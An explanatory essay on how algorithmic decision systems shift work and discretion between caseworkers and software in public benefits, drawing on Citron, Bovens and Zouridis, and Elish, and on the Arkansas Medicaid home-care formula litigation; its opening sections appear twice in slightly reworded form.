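# How algorithmic systems reallocate tasks between humans and machines in decisions

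## The steps of a decision and how software changes who does them

Algorithmic decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about individual people or help officials and professionals make them. Welfare agencies use them to work out who gets a benefit and how much. Courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, lenders use them to score borrowers, and hospitals use them to read scans. The simplest are if/then rules that a programmer copied from a statute. Others are statistical models fitted to thousands of past cases or, most recently, language models that draft the text of a ruling. The program often comes from a vendor, a company that builds or supplies it for the body that uses it. Many systems are proprietary, meaning the owner keeps their workings secret, usually as a trade secret.

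A decision about a person involves collecting facts, interpreting them, choosing an outcome and acting on it. Software can take over any of these steps without changing the others, which makes it hard to answer the common question of whether the human or the machine decides. It is more useful to ask which steps the software has taken over and what the remaining person can still do. The next questions concern the data, whether the affected person can see and contest the reasoning, and who is responsible for mistakes.

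### One claim, four stages

The usual way of dividing a decision into steps comes from research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work alongside machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying out that action.

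A US adjudicator deciding an unemployment claim mainly checks whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether she left the job through no fault of her own, which can include leaving to care for a sick relative (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024, *The Spectrum of AI Integration*). Suppose a cook quits a restaurant to look after her sick father and applies for benefits.

A caseworker working alone follows roughly these steps. She reads the form, asks the restaurant for pay records, and rings the cook about a missing page, learning on the call that the cook left to care for a father (gathering). She adds up the wages and compares the cook's account with the employer's, which says only that the cook "quit" (analysing). She decides that caring for a father is a good enough reason to leave (choosing). Then she writes the letter and sets up the payments (carrying out). Because one person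 does all of it, what she learns at one stage, such as the cook's reason for leaving, can correct another.

Software can be added at each stage. An online form replaces the paper one, and the program pulls wage records from another agency's database. It totals the wages, compares the employer's reason for the departure with the cook's, and perhaps calculates a score for how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. It can then show the caseworker a recommended decision or issue the decision itself. Finally, it sends the letter and starts or stops the payments. The output depends on a data assumption, an unstated belief about what the data represent. For example, the program may treat the employer's entry, "quit", as the reason the cook left, when it is the reason her employer picked from a list.

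The model is useful because it lets each stage be automated to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues use a scale of ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help, and at the highest, it makes all the decisions without human input. An agency could fully automate the gathering of information and leave the choice to a person. They also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A caseworker who used to investigate claims now reviews information on a screen, which is a different job in which different mistakes can occur.

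### Displace, suggest, preclude

The software can act in three ways at any stage. It *displaces* when it does a task that a person used to do. It *suggests* when it gives a score, draft or recommendation and a person makes the formal decision. It *precludes* when its design removes an option, information or a chance to intervene that a person used to have. The examples below apply each term to the cook's claim.

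| Stage | Displace | Suggest | Preclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The program collects her wage records | The program lists documents the caseworker might request | The form has no box for explaining why she left |
| Analysing | The program totals her wages | The program shows the caseworker a fraud score | The screen hides the entries behind the score |
| Choosing | The program refuses the claim | The program drafts a refusal for the caseworker to approve | The menu of outcomes has no "good reason for leaving" |
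| Carrying out | The program sends the letter and stops payment | The program proposes a stop date for the caseworker to confirm | Payment stops overnight, before anyone can phone |

One system can easily do all three. It might collect the wage records itself (displace), send the caseworker a draft refusal (suggest), and use a form with nowhere to mention a sick father (preclude). Its owner could truthfully say that it leaves the final decision to a human, but the caseworker would be working from a file that lacks the decisive fact.

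Preclusion is the easiest of these to overlook because nothing visible happens. Danielle Citron's 2008 article *Technological Due Process* gives an example from Florida. In 2005, the state's online benefits application made people choose their status from a menu that had no entry for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Eligibility workers could not overrule the menu because the online form was the only way to apply.

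That example bears on a current disagreement about how much regulation such tools need. Martin and colleagues rank the possible uses of AI in an unemployment claim by their probable influence on the outcome. Software that turns scanned documents into readable text ranks near the bottom. Tools that check draft decisions for errors, group similar cases and flag suspected fraud rank higher, and programs that decide the claim alone rank highest. They object to rules that require the same safeguards for all of these uses, and they have a point, since human decisions are also unreliable. In 2022, they note, nearly half of denials in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, were either wrongly decided by a person or lacked proper notice. But the drop-down menu in Florida was simpler than anything on their list and still settled the matter before a claim existed, so a tool's sophistication is a poor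 guide to how much it precludes.

When software only makes a recommendation, the outcome depends on how the person responds. She can *override* the software, which means departing from its recommendation or default action, or she can give her *sign-off*, which is a formal approval with any amount of scrutiny. The sign-off alone doesn't show whether she spent an hour reading or four seconds.

The worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Citron takes the idea from research on aircraft crews, in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues describe people using the machine as a short cut instead of seeking out and weighing information themselves. She adds that workers who come to see themselves as data processors lose the motivation to learn the rules and, eventually, the skill to check the computer. She concludes that "little meaningful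 difference exists" between a system that suggests and one that decides. That is a strong claim to base largely on cockpits and control rooms. Studies of bail judges and child-protection screeners directly examine how far it holds for officials.

### Where the discretion goes

The best-known account of where a caseworker's judgement moves when software displaces her is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, by the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002). They start from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with citizens and has considerable discretion in applying the rules.

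Officials at the Dutch student-grants office once used their own judgment. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. In the mid-1960s the office began using computers, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step forces an office to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. By the time they wrote, students were entering their own data and the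 clerks were disappearing too. They call this next stage a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles a routine case.

They argue that the discretion now belongs to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who choose the definitions, settle what vague terms mean and link agencies' databases. The student-grants designers, for instance, based their algorithm on a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. In the cook's case, a programmer has to decide whether "caring for a family member" covers a father-in-law. The programmer's answer applies to every claimant, so a mistake can harm many people, while a caseworker's mistake would harm only one.

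The change can improve decisions. A program will not take into account whether you came by car, as an official looking out of the window might. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that encode specialists' rules) supported them fully. But a footnote adds that most of the errors in that research occurred where the program gave only partial support, because the civil servants relied on it too heavily. The half-automated office, with a person still at the screen, may therefore be the worst of the three arrangements. This is only one study of rule-based programs from 2000, too little to support a firm conclusion, but it challenges the common assumption that keeping some human in the process must be safer than keeping none.

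A fully automated office can no longer make exceptions for unusual cases. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system of 1990, the law no longer allowed this, and the collection agency had no means of doing it. Bovens and Zouridis argue that officials used to be arbitrary by playing favourites, and that the new danger is that rules are applied so rigidly that the results are arbitrary. They propose that parliament review the translation of law into code, since that translation is a kind of legislating. They also propose that agencies publish their decision trees and that "hardship clauses" let citizens raise circumstances that the algorithm does not cover.

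Their account covers large offices that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and it leaves out teaching, nursing and policing. They also had hand-written rules in mind. With a statistical model, the designers choose the past cases and the outcome to predict. They still exercise discretion, but it is harder to find because nobody writes down a rule about fathers-in-law.

### A rule and a ruling at once

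Citron asks how this shift affects the law meant to keep agencies fair. US administrative law has long divided agency action into two kinds. In an *adjudication*, the agency decides about a particular person based on her own facts, and she gets notice and a hearing. In *rulemaking*, it sets policy for many people at once, and the public can see the proposed rule and comment on it, but nobody gets an individual hearing. Two old tax cases illustrate the difference. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that owners who faced a special tax because of their own circumstances were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it held that people who faced an across-the-board tax were not, since not everyone can have a direct voice in a general rule.

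When an agency automates a benefit, its code both makes rules and applies them to individuals. Programmers translate the policy into a computer language, and the translation changes it. Food-stamp law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The agency would then have made a new rule that the public never saw, and the program would apply it as though it were settled law. Citron counts more than nine hundred incorrect rules that programmers wrote into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007.

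Her worked example shows why neither set of protections fits. A sixty-year-old woman loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks, and then lives on the street. Under federal law she is homeless, which can raise her food-stamp allotment. The caseworker enters the facts, the program does not classify her as homeless, and the caseworker accepts the result. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, or someone may have coded a rule that excludes people who have stayed with relatives. The cause may also have been the caseworker's answer to whether the woman was a "beggar", a question included in the program although no federal or state policy called for it. The woman should have had a proper hearing if the facts were wrong, or a chance to comment on the rule before it took effect if the rule was wrong, but she cannot tell which happened.

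Caseworkers also misread rules, and written code can be inspected in a way that a caseworker's habits cannot. But this requires that someone be allowed to inspect the code and that the program keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. The systems that Citron examined in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail, although their designers could have included one.

### What due process requires

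Due process is the duty to give a person notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond before taking away something she is entitled to. In the United States it rests on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect life, liberty and property against government action, and the courts count a statutory benefit such as Medicaid as property. A private lender or insurer is in a different position and answers mainly to statutes and contracts. (European law has a separate rule on automated decisions, which reaches private firms as well.)

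The landmark welfare case is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, brought by New York City residents who received financial aid. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that an agency must hold a hearing *before* it cuts off aid. The hearing need not resemble a trial, but the recipient must get timely notice detailing the reasons for the cutoff. She must also have an effective chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present her arguments and evidence orally to the person deciding. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The decision-maker must be impartial and must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

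Software can make the requirements on that list harder to meet. An agency can't detail its reasons if its notice generator prints only "denied". A fraud score may take the place of the adverse witness. Impartiality is also harder to ensure. Citron points out that courts disqualify a hearing officer for a personal connection or a financial stake in the case, but not for trusting computers too much.

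*Goldberg* concerned welfare that people were already receiving. How much procedure some other benefit calls for, such as the cook's unemployment pay, depends on a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose;
- the risk of an erroneous decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
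- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Citron argues that this test works badly for software. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the cook stands to lose $6,000, and that an expert would charge $60,000 to read the code and find the faulty rule. In her case alone, the safeguard costs ten times what it could save, so a court will refuse it. But suppose the same rule has affected 2,000 claimants. Once programmers correct the rule, applying the correction to all of them costs almost nothing extra, so the expert's work comes to $30 a claim, with $12 million at stake. *Mathews* was designed for costs like those of hearings, which the agency pays each time it holds one. A court that applies the test to a single case counts the full cost of decoding the software but only a small fraction of the benefit.

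The calculation holds only if the mistake is in the shared code. If a clerk mistyped one wage figure, the expert will find nothing that helps anybody else, and a court often can't know in advance which kind of mistake it faces. Martin and colleagues draw a different lesson from *Mathews*. They argue that because process must match risk, a search tool should not trigger the same safeguards as a program that denies claims by itself, and that elaborate procedure also harms the people it keeps waiting. Both readings seem right to me, within limits.

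## The steps of a decision and how software changes who does them

Algorithmic decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about individual people, or help officials and professionals make them. Welfare agencies use them to work out who gets a benefit and how much. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, lenders use them to score borrowers, and hospitals use them to read scans. The simplest systems apply if/then rules that a programmer copied from a statute. Others are statistical models built from patterns in thousands of past cases or, most recently, language models that draft rulings. An outside company, called a vendor, often builds or supplies the program. Many systems are proprietary, meaning the owner keeps their workings confidential, usually as a trade secret.

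To make a decision about a person, somebody has to collect facts, interpret them, choose an outcome and act on it. Software can take over any of these steps without changing the others, so it is hard to say whether the human or the machine decides, which is what people tend to ask. It helps to ask instead which steps the software has taken over and what the remaining person can still do. The next questions are about the data, whether the affected person can see and contest the reasoning, and who answers for mistakes.

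### One claim, four stages

The usual way of dividing a decision into steps comes from research on people who work alongside machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

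According to *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a US adjudicator reviewing an unemployment claim mainly checks whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether she left the job through no fault of her own, which can include leaving to care for a sick relative. For example, a cook might quit her restaurant job to look after her father and apply for benefits.

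A caseworker working alone handles the case roughly as follows. She reads the form, asks the restaurant for pay records, and calls the cook because a page is missing (gathering). She adds up the wages and compares the cook's account with that of the employer, who wrote only that the cook "quit" (analysing). She decides that caring for a father is a good enough reason (choosing). Then she writes the letter and sets up the payments (carrying out). Because she does all of it, what she learns at one stage can correct her work at another. For example, she also hears about the father when she calls about the missing page.

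Software can do work at each stage. An online form replaces the paper one, and the program pulls wage records from another agency's database. It totals the wages, compares the employer's reason for the departure with the cook's, and perhaps scores how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. It can then recommend a decision to the caseworker or issue the decision itself. Finally, it sends the letter and starts or stops the payments. The output depends on a data assumption, an unstated belief about what the data represent. For example, the program may treat the employer's entry, "quit", as the reason the cook left, when it is the reason her employer picked from a list.

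The model is useful because it treats the automation of each stage separately. Parasuraman and colleagues rate each function on a ten-level scale, from the computer offering no help to the computer making all the decisions without human input. An agency could fully automate the gathering of information and leave the choice to a person. They also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a caseworker who used to investigate claims now reviews information on a screen, which is a different job with different possible mistakes.

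### Displace, suggest, preclude

Software can act in three ways at any stage of a decision. It *displaces* a person when it does a task that the person used to do. It *suggests* when it gives a score, draft or recommendation and a person makes the formal decision. It *precludes* when its design removes an option, a piece of information or a chance to intervene that a person used to have.

| Stage | Displace | Suggest | Preclude |
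|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The program collects her wage records | The program lists documents the caseworker might request | The form has no box for explaining why she left |
| Analysing | The program totals her wages | The program shows the caseworker a fraud score | The screen hides the entries behind the score |
| Choosing | The program refuses the claim | The program drafts a refusal for the caseworker to approve | The menu of outcomes has no "good reason for leaving" |
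| Carrying out | The program sends the letter and stops payment | The program proposes a stop date for the caseworker to confirm | Payment stops overnight, before anyone can phone |

One system can do all three. It might collect the wage records itself (displace), send the caseworker a draft refusal (suggest), and use a form with no place to mention a sick father (preclude). Its owner could truthfully say that it leaves the final decision to a human, even though the caseworker would be deciding without knowing about the father's illness, which is the decisive fact.

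Preclusion is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. Citron's 2008 law-review article *Technological Due Process* gives an example from Florida. In 2005, the state's online benefits application made people choose their status from a menu that had no entry for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. Eligibility workers could not overrule the menu because the online form was the only way to apply.

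That example bears on a disagreement about how much regulation such tools need. Martin and colleagues rank the possible uses of AI in an unemployment claim by how much they are likely to influence the outcome. Near the low end is software that turns scanned documents into readable text, followed by tools that check draft decisions for errors, group similar cases and flag suspected fraud. At the high end, the program decides the claim alone. Martin and colleagues object to rules that require the same safeguards for all of these uses. Their objection is reasonable, since human decisions are often flawed too. They note that in 2022 nearly half of denials in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, either rested on a human decision-maker's mistake or lacked proper notice. But a tool's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it precludes. The drop-down menu in Florida was simpler than almost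 anything on their list, and it settled the matter before a claim existed.

When software only suggests, the outcome depends on what the person does next. She can *override* the software, which means departing from what it recommended or would do by default, or she can give her *sign-off*, which means formally approving, however closely she checked. An observer who sees only the sign-off can't tell whether she spent an hour reading or four seconds.

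The worry here is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Citron takes the idea from research on aircraft crews by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who describe people using the machine as a shortcut instead of seeking out and weighing information themselves. Over time, workers who come to see themselves as data processors also lose the motivation to learn the rules, and eventually the skill to check the computer at all. On this view, "little meaningful difference exists" between a system that suggests and one that decides. That is a strong claim to base largely on research about machine operators. Studies of bail judges and child-protection screeners directly examine how far it holds for officials.

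### Where the discretion goes

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the classic account of where a caseworker's judgement moves when software displaces her. It starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with citizens and has real latitude in applying the rules.

The Dutch student-grants office once relied on such officials. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. In the mid-1960s the office began using computers, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step forces an office to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials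 did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 statute laid down the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. By the time they wrote, students were entering their own data and the clerks were disappearing too. This is a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles a routine case.

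They argue that the discretion now belongs to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who choose the definitions, settle what vague terms mean and link agencies' databases. The designers of the student-grants system, for instance, wrote one reading of the travel-expense rules into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected that reading. In the cook's case, a programmer has to decide whether "caring for a family member" covers a father-in-law. If the programmer gets this wrong, the error affects every such claim rather than the single one a caseworker would have decided.

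One argument for the change is that a program isn't influenced by things an official might notice, such as whether you came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that encode specialists' rules) supported them fully. But a footnote adds that most of the errors in that research occurred where the program gave only partial support, because the civil servants relied on it too heavily. Having a person and a program share the decision may therefore be worse than leaving it entirely to either. This is a single study of rule-based programs from 2000, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, it is some evidence against the common assumption that keeping a person in the process must be safer than keeping none.

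A fully automated office loses the ability to treat exceptional cases differently. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system of 1990, the law no longer allowed this, and the collection agency had no means of doing it. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the danger of arbitrary decisions now comes from excessive rigidity rather than from officials playing favourites. They propose that parliament review the translation of law into code, since that translation is a kind of legislating. They also want agencies to publish their decision trees, and "hardship clauses" that let citizens raise circumstances the algorithm does not account for.

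Their account covers large offices that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and it leaves aside teaching, nursing and policing. They also had hand-written rules in mind. If a statistical model does the work, its designers still exercise discretion when they choose the past cases and the outcome to predict, but that discretion is harder to find because nobody writes down a rule about fathers-in-law.

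### A rule and a ruling at once

Citron asks how this shift affects the law that keeps agencies fair. US administrative law has long divided what agencies do into adjudication and rulemaking. In an *adjudication*, the agency decides about a particular person based on her circumstances, and she gets notice and a hearing. In *rulemaking*, it sets policy for many people. Nobody gets an individual hearing, but the public can see the proposed rule and comment on it. Two Supreme Court tax cases illustrate the distinction. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), the Court gave due-process protection to owners who faced a special tax because of their own circumstances. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it refused a hearing to people who faced an across-the-board tax, since not everyone can have a direct voice in a general rule.

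Code can make a rule and apply it to individuals at the same time. To automate a benefit, programmers translate the policy into a computer language, and the translation can change the policy. Food-stamp law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The agency would then have made a new rule that the public never saw, and the program would apply it as though it were settled law. Citron counts more than nine hundred incorrect rules that programmers wrote into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007.

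An example in the article shows why neither set of protections fits. A sixty-year-old woman loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks, and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can raise her food-stamp allotment. The caseworker enters the facts, but the program does not classify her as homeless, and the caseworker accepts the result. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, or someone may have coded a rule that excludes people who have stayed with relatives. The result may also have come from the answer to a question about whether she was a "beggar", which the program included although no federal or state policy called for it. She needed a proper hearing if the facts were wrong, or a chance to comment on the rule before it took effect if the rule was wrong. She cannot tell which protection she missed because she does not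 know what caused the error.

Caseworkers have always misread rules too. Unlike a caseworker's habits, written code can be inspected, provided that somebody is allowed to inspect it and the program keeps an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. The benefits systems that Citron examined in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail, although their designers could have included one.

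### What due process requires

Due process is the duty to give a person notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond before taking away something she is entitled to. In the United States it rests on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect life, liberty and property against government action, and the courts treat a statutory benefit such as Medicaid as property. A private lender or insurer is in a different position and answers mainly to statutes and contracts. (European law has a separate rule on automated decisions, which reaches private firms as well.)

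The landmark welfare case is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1970 in a suit by New York City residents who received financial aid. The Court held that an agency must hold a hearing before it cuts off aid. The hearing need not resemble a trial, but the recipient must get timely notice detailing the reasons for the cutoff. She must also have an effective chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present her own arguments and evidence orally to the decision-maker. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The decision-maker must be impartial and state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

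Software can make the requirements of a fair hearing harder to meet. An agency can't detail its reasons if its software records only "denied". A fraud score may take the place of an adverse witness who could have been questioned. Impartiality is also harder to ensure. Citron points out that courts typically disqualify a hearing officer for a personal connection or a financial stake in the case, but not for trusting computers too much.

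*Goldberg* concerned welfare that people were already receiving. How much procedure some other benefit calls for, such as the cook's unemployment pay, depends on a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose;
- the risk of an erroneous decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
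- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Citron argues that this test works badly for software. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cook stands to lose $6,000 and an expert would charge $60,000 to read the code and find the faulty rule. In her case alone, the safeguard costs ten times what it could save, so a court will probably refuse it. But if the same rule has affected 2,000 claimants, correcting it once fixes it for all of them at almost no extra cost. The expert's work then comes to $30 a claim, with $12 million at stake. The *Mathews* test suits safeguards like hearings, which the agency must pay for each time. A court that applies it to a single case about software counts the full cost of decoding the program but only a small fraction of the benefit.

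The arithmetic works only if the mistake is in the shared code. If a clerk mistyped one wage figure, the expert will find nothing that helps anyone else, and a court often can't know in advance which kind of mistake it is dealing with. Martin and colleagues draw a different lesson from *Mathews*. Because process must match risk, they argue, a search tool should not trigger the same safeguards as a program that denies claims by itself, and elaborate procedure also harms people by making them wait. The two readings are compatible, but both depend on someone knowing how risky a given tool is, and an agency doesn't know that if it has never looked for coding errors.

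### Who answers for the result

Responsibility for a decision includes three separate duties: explaining it, correcting it, and paying for any harm it causes. Before software was introduced, the same agency handled all three. The caseworker could explain why she had refused an application, she or her superior could reverse the refusal, and the agency paid for any harm.

Software divides the work of explaining a decision, correcting it and paying for mistakes among different people. The caseworker named on the cook's letter may not know how the system produced the fraud score. The vendor's engineers could explain it, but they never meet the cook, and the vendor may call the explanation a trade secret. If the system allows overrides, the caseworker can correct the cook's file, but only a programmer can correct the rule. The agency and the vendor can argue for years over who must pay under their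 contract, while the cook goes without the money.

However, when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the human operator closest to it, even if that person had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

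Her evidence comes mostly from accidents. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. All 228 people on board died. American news reports led with the pilots. Further down they mentioned that Airbus had known of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. The rules push the same way. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does, and the certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. After that, the only part left that can officially fail is the human. (Elish has no quarrel with autopilots as such, and grants that automation has made flying much safer.)

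The caseworker could be in the same position, because she signed the refusal, even if the form hid the father and the draft arrived already written. But Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she does not expect a crumple zone in every automated system. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already assigned fault. Wrong benefit decisions also mostly come to light slowly, one letter at a time, which may give people a chance to consider causes beyond the caseworker, but the claimant bears the loss in the meantime.

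## Home-care hours set by formula in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people at home with washing, dressing, eating and getting out of bed. Many of these people qualify for a nursing home or another institution, which usually costs the state more. In Arkansas, nurses decided how much help each person got until 2016, when the state began using a formula instead. Idaho had introduced a new formula in 2011. Both states then cut many people's care, and some of those people sued. The Arkansas rulings mostly concerned how the state had announced the change, while the Idaho court examined the formula itself.

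### From a nurse's judgement to a tier

In *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, Brown, Richardson and colleagues describe how the switch affected Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in the small Arkansas town of Cash. He has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and change position. The state used to pay for his parents to look after him for 56 hours a week, based on a nurse's assessment. The new system cut this to 32 hours, although his condition had not changed.

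Under the old method the nurse visited, asked about the person's health and daily life, and settled on a number of hours, up to a maximum of 56 a week. Two nurses might settle on different numbers. But a nurse could also allow for something that no question covered, such as a relative who was no longer strong enough to lift the person. The new method worked like this:

1. A nurse still visited once a year. She asked 286 questions, by the count of a news report in the AI Incident Database, on everything from mental health to managing money, and typed in the answers.
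2. The software picked out about 60 of the answers and scored them.
3. It followed a kind of flowchart to place the person in a tier, called a Resource Utilization Group.
4. It looked up the number of hours that Arkansas had fixed for that tier.

The nurse still gathered the information, but the software took over the analysis and the decision. Midpage (2017), a legal research service, notes in its summary of a later court opinion that the tiers came with fixed allotments and left the nurse no discretion. She could not change an allotment of 32 hours, even if she thought it was too few. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalls nurses telling his clients that the computer had done it, not them.

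That was not quite true, since the answers she typed in could change the result. For some people, a score of three instead of four on one of a handful of questions reduced their care by dozens of hours a month. But she doesn't seem to have known which answers counted.

The sorting method came from interRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers whose president was Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan. A vendor, the Center for Information Management, turned the method into software. Arkansas chose the hours for each tier.

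According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, in *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), 47% of participants lost hours. One was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, whose care was cut from 46 hours a week to 35. Brown and colleagues present an average 43% reduction in hours as the effect on the whole programme, but in Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, that figure is the plaintiffs' allegation about their own hours. The plaintiffs were seven severely disabled people with good reason to sue, so the average change across the programme was almost certainly smaller. State officials said that a substantial share of people had gained hours, though recipients complained that the state could not produce the data.

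### An error found on the witness stand

Jacobs took the state to federal court, with De Liban as her lawyer. At the trial in October 2016, De Liban questioned Fries about the method and asked whether he could sort a person into a tier from the assessment report. Fries said he could and looked over Jacobs's numbers. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation. It had placed Jacobs in a less severe category than she belonged in.

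The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. The litigation also revealed that the vendor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The Markup (2020) reports that these problems reduced home-care hours for hundreds of people.

The vendor's president, Douglas Zimmer, called the cerebral palsy problem "an error on our part". Whether the diabetes omission was an error is more disputed. New York uses the same version as Arkansas, and Fries has described the choice between the two versions as a marginal call, not an error. Yet his report to the state found that the omission had worked against about 19% of beneficiaries, and that the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. Either version would have been a reasonable choice, but nobody at the Arkansas agency appears to have chosen between them or known that there were two.

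The software relied on the assumption that its 60 or so answers captured everything that affects a person's need for care. Some answers were accurate but misleading. De Liban found that one assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person because the person was an amputee. A nurse setting the hours herself would almost certainly not have taken that as a sign of good health.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenging the Machine* that letting people contest decisions can reveal systemic errors as well as correct individual cases. The Arkansas appeals did not reveal systemic errors. Of 196 people who appealed at one point before the federal ruling, nine won, mostly Legal Aid clients who fought on procedural grounds. If an appellant did not know that the formula left out diabetes, neither they nor the hearing officer had a reason to bring it up.

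### What the Arkansas courts decided

Jacobs's case was about what the state owed her personally. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for her on notice. The state had to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for a cut, and it promised to do the same for everyone else. She lost on a second claim, that the state had no "ascertainable standards", meaning rules clear enough for a person to test a decision against. Brown and colleagues explain that the judge was satisfied because the state had handed over the algorithm during the lawsuit, and did not require a general explanation of how it worked. Arkansas could therefore keep the formula if its notices gave specific reasons for cuts. It changed its notices and resumed cutting hours.

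Ledgerwood and six other recipients then challenged the formula in state court, arguing that it was a rule adopted without proper notice. Arkansas law, like federal law, requires public comment on new rules. In late 2015 the department had published a notice about renewing and combining its home-care programmes. The plaintiffs objected that this notice never mentioned the new method of setting hours, an example of the problem Citron described, in which a new rule is hidden in code.

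In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. It found that the cuts caused irreparable harm, meaning harm that later payment could not repair. The plaintiffs had described going without food and lying in soiled clothes. The court also found that they were likely to win on the notice question and did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. It did not decide whether the formula measured needs correctly.

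The ruling against the formula rested on a lack of proper notice, so Arkansas could bring the formula back by giving that notice, and it tried to do so quickly. On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule. Later that week legislators approved an emergency rule that reinstated the formula, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen blocked that rule too and held the department in contempt. The department then put an amended tool through the ordinary rulemaking procedure, and Griffen lifted the May ban. In April 2019 the Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the state's appeal against that ban as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

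A week later, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that the emergency rule had been valid and overturned the contempt finding, according to Justia's summary of the second *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* ruling (2019). One justice, Kemp, dissented, writing that the department "appears to have circumvented" Griffen's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

By then the formula was no longer in use. Brown and colleagues credit the public comments, which pushed the state to overhaul the tool and describe it more clearly, and continued pressure on the legislature, which made the department abandon it. Citron's remedy of public comment on code did work here, about three years after the first cuts.

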